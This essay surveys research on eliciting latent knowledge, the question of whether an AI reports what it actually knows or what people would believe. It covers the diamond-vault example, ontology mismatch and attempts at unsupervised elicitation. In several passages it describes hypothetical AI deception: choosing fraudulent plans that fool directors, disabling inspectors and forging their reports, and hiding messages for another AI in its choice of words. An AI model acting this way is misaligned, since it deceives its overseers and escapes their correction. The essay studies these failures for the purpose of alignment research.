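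Suppose its developers train it to predict a philosopher's verdicts. They can't find her in a model made of fields and tell the AI to defer to her. They can only reward it when its output matches hers. If she speaks her verdicts aloud and a computer stores them, at least three rules would earn full marks:

| What the AI predicts | While she is answering | After she has left |
|---|---|---|
| Her judgment | Her verdict | What she would have said |
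| The sound waves in one part of the room | Her verdict | Traffic noise |
| The contents of one part of the computer's memory | Her verdict | Whatever another program stores there |

An AI that had learned to predict the sound waves would still have a definite quantity to maximise after she left, but maximising it would probably not achieve anything she wanted. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a similar danger on a larger scale. An AI whose goal is to keep "humans" around might replace people with something that fits its own concept of "human" but takes fewer resources.

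### Would more training or testing solve this?

The participant who had suggested simulating a philosopher expected training to prevent such mistakes. To predict the next word of a book from physics, an AI has to simulate the writer and read the word off the simulation. Doing this for a huge number of writers would give it a lot of practice at reading people's opinions off a physical model. A rule about the air in one room wouldn't help it predict the words of the next book.

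This answers the examples in the table well. It is less convincing against a broader rule, such as predicting whatever text ends up under the philosopher's name. That rule would work for nearly every book in the training data, but an AI following it could satisfy it with a forgery.

The same participant thought that someone could always be present. The other commenter doubted that people would check every output of a system like ChatGPT before users saw it. Even a person who is present may not understand what the AI is doing.

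The two also disagreed about whether this is a special problem. Machine-learning engineers use the term "distribution shift" for cases where a system meets situations that differ systematically from its training data. They routinely hold back some data to test for failures in such situations, and they change the system if it does badly. The participant who defended training argued that a system could learn the wrong target even with familiar concepts, and might learn the right target with alien ones. If a system got worse on new data, its owners would lose money and have a strong reason to fix it.

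The other commenter replied that the test data usually comes from the same sources as the training data. If the philosopher's verdicts always pass through the same computer, the verdicts used in the tests do too. And when nobody is there to judge an action, the verdict a person would have given is never recorded, so no test can compare the AI's prediction with it.

Distribution shift can cause mistakes whether or not a system's ontology is alien, but the ontology affects which mistakes are likely. As the commenter on Wentworth's side accepted, a system that represents the philosopher's beliefs can learn to predict her verdicts from them. In a system that represents only fields, her beliefs have no special status, and a rule about sound waves may be much simpler than a rule about her beliefs.

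### Asking an AI what it knows

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues grant most of Gooen's objection at the start. They count an answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. One sign that it understands is that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. The difficulty is training the AI to answer from what it knows.

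In their example of the diamond in the vault, a predictor forecasts the camera's video for each plan. The researchers want to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They want the reporter to be a direct translator, not a human simulator, which would answer "yes" for any fake that could fool a person.

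The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch the videos and answer questions about them, and the developers hope that the reporter will stay truthful when a stronger AI takes over. Suppose there are 1,000 training videos and people judge all of them correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator then both match every answer, so training doesn't favor either. If people get ten videos wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 answers, but the direct translator matches only 990.

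*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows this obstacle in a diagram of causes and effects. In its example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers never observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

Christiano and his colleagues look for better training data by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a case in which it would fail. For example, the builder might propose that a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then reveal what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the cameras' software, and the operator exploits number 9. The watchers consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitates them gives the wrong answer.

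But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws gets this case right. It would still fail if a stronger AI used a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people such facts, but teaching people everything the predictor knows might take far more computation than training the predictor.

### Why penalties can favour the human simulator

If both reporters fit the training data, developers could penalise some other feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. The human simulator needs a description of how people think, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor.

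The result depends on how long those rules are. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, whatever the predictor is like, and the direct translator has to cover 10,000 concepts:

| What the predictor represents | Average rule | Direct translator | Human simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 100 bits | 1 million bits | 10 million bits | Direct translator |
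| Particles or fields | 10,000 bits | 100 million bits | 10 million bits | Human simulator |

To answer a question about how many people are in a room, a translator might have to work from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. The human simulator skips these steps by using only the predicted video.

Penalising computation has a similar weakness. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the direct translator has to read each one once, the translator needs at least 10¹³ steps. A human simulator that could judge the video in 10¹² steps would receive a smaller penalty. Christiano and his colleagues are more hopeful about this approach, though, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. If the training questions were hard enough to answer using only the video, the human simulator might need more computation than the translator.

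*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers a penalty for using results that the predictor computes later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the video will show. But the penalty can favor the human simulator if the thief disables the camera first, because the predictor then works out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft succeeds.

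Another penalty relies on the fact that a human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos, while a direct translator fits only one. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator could get round this by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. This is especially easy if the predictor works in low-level physics. Such a predictor may track an enormous number of atoms, but they all follow the same few laws, so it could have a short description. (It would also need to know how atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, which is much harder to describe.)

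Christiano and his colleagues use physics because it gives clear examples, but they think a clean physical mismatch is unlikely and would be comparatively easy to translate. Scientists could trace how the new structures make up the old ones, and nobody could keep adding layers of physics forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

This is reassuring about the diamond, since its location is a simple fact about where some carbon atoms are, but less so about whether a clerk believes or has consented to something. The report mostly leaves such cases aside and concentrates on questions with unambiguous answers.

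Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that some method works in every case, and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook. Early in 2022 his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It awarded prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had published, but it found new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

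In one proposal, developers would penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch. The human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays "gone". But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely change the predictor's internal state but would greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

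Other entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The reporter could cheat by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words.

### Predicting approval and deserving it

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the same distinction with trees. People can mistake a papier-mâché fake for a real tree. An AI that predicts people benefits from learning how they judge whether something is a tree, including when they will be fooled. It gains much less from learning what a tree really is, which people might agree on only after years of studying biology, if ever.

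A system that predicts approval perfectly can therefore be dangerous if it also chooses the actions. Suppose the AI running the company considers 1,000 plans. 990 are honest, and the directors would rate the best of these 8 out of 10. The other ten falsify the accounts so skilfully that the directors would rate them 9. Picking a plan at random would result in fraud 1 per cent of the time, but an AI that picks the plan with the highest predicted rating will always choose fraud, and better predictions won't prevent this.

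To fix this, the AI could tell the simulated directors about the fraud before asking them to rate the plan, but it would first have to find the fraud in its own model and describe it in terms they understand. That is what a direct translator does, so simulating the directors doesn't remove the need for one. In the essay on trees, a person is in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule. The person may fully understand that we want to know what is really happening, but still has to extract it from the simulation.

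The AI could instead have a simulated auditor visit the company. This avoids some of the translation and would expose a crude fake, but it would fail if the fraud could also fool the auditor. In the vault report, Christiano and his colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which the AI disables real inspectors and writes their reports itself.

Even an accurate translation would not be enough, because the builders would still have to make the AI pursue the translated goal. In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky wrote that he was also concerned that machine-learning methods may not reliably aim an AI at anything its builders choose, even if its ontology contains a short enough version of the goal. He guessed that this concern explained more of their disagreement. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either.

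How much this matters depends on how hard the system optimises. A commenter on the essay about trees suggested that ordinary human judgment, mistakes included, might be good enough for an honest and correctable AI that helps people build its successor. The author found that plausible, but was mainly thinking of systems far beyond human ability.

### A goal defined by a simulated verdict

The directors' first reaction is a poor guide to the company's interests, but they might judge much better after unlimited time and study. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used this idea to define a goal for an AI. Roughly, the definition works like this:

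1. Record one person's brain in great detail, and find a mathematical model that explains the recordings.
2. Place the modelled person in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer.
3. Let the person think, run simulations and create helpers for as long as they like, and then output a number.
4. Give the AI the goal of making that number as high as possible.

The person could use the computer to simulate worlds like ours, watch what the AI does there and choose the number accordingly. The AI doesn't have to run this process. It only has to reason about the likely result, much as we can guess that a friend would object to torture without simulating the friend's brain. *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler version, in which the value of a possible world w is:

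U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

This approach is attractive mainly because the designers need to specify only one person and a way of reading that person's answer, rather than define "company", "consent" or "harm". Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

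Critics raised many difficulties in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short summary of the idea. One was that the AI might be unable to work out anything useful from the definition. A critic imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which nobody can practically recover the original. An exhaustive search could still recover the recordings in principle, so the definition would pick out the same person. Torture would be just as bad under that definition, but the AI couldn't learn that from the hash.

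Christiano hoped the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them questions. The critic wondered what it could ask, since nobody knew how to define "torture" for it. This objection is weaker now that language models can discuss torture in ordinary words, but they still can't check what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection.

The person might also change too much. One commenter imagined being shut in a box for life to decide whether to cure someone of cancer, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues. Another commenter thought it would be far too hard for one person to keep everyone's values stable for so long.

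The person would also soon realise that the situation was hypothetical. Christiano admitted that this would change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. If the simulated people were partly selfish, they might direct the AI to serve them instead of real people.

The 2021 report contains a revised version that stays closer to ordinary life. The AI considers people who might exist tomorrow, such as the owner if it locks the door tonight and the owner if it doesn't, instead of imagining one person's final verdict. Today's owner decides which of these people to trust, mainly by asking whether each is safe and living normally. The chosen person then decides whom to trust next, and so on, until someone is wise enough to judge the distant future.

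The revised goal avoids strange environments and unlimited computers, but it only works if the AI answers truthfully about each step. Otherwise the AI could choose a future in which actors have replaced the owner's family, or in which tiny machines control the owner's brain, as long as everything looked normal. The goal therefore depends on solving the problem of the vault. It also depends on people judging their own situation fairly. Someone who noticed that the AI had gone wrong earlier might not report it, because the AI could then choose a different future without them.

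### Can today's models report more than people believe?

Recent experiments show that a language model can give better answers than the people who would normally train it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers in which the model can predict each answer well from the others.

In one test, the model saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time on 100 test pairs. The new method reached 80 per cent, the same as when the researchers used the correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not produce this accuracy. A perfect simulation of the annotators would have scored about 60 per cent, so the method recovered something from the model that their judgments did not contain.

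A serious weakness of the method is that it finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. Researchers showed this with poems. They defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, and tested whether the method would find this rule. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. In the vault, what people will believe might be more prominent than what is true, and answers based on human belief could be very consistent with one another.

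Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual test data makes such methods look better than they are, because it often contains no feature more prominent than truth, has balanced numbers of examples, and includes only questions the model can answer definitely. They built data sets that each lacked one of these advantages. On these they tested methods that use no labels, as well as training on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones, which is the obvious way to train the vault's reporter. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

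A newer approach tries to use differences between evaluators. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, conditions it on that quality, and then asks it for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. There is some reason to expect the model to know more than its answers show, since earlier studies found that models can often tell whether their own answers are likely to be right. But the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model could extrapolate to someone who knows the truth, or to a very careful person who has still seen only the video.

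These experiments also use language models and test concepts people have words for, such as an author's sex. The test with the poems suggests that the label-free method would do much worse on a system in which human categories were not prominent. A physical predictor might contain all the facts about the company and its directors, but a search for answers that fit together could find some other pattern instead.
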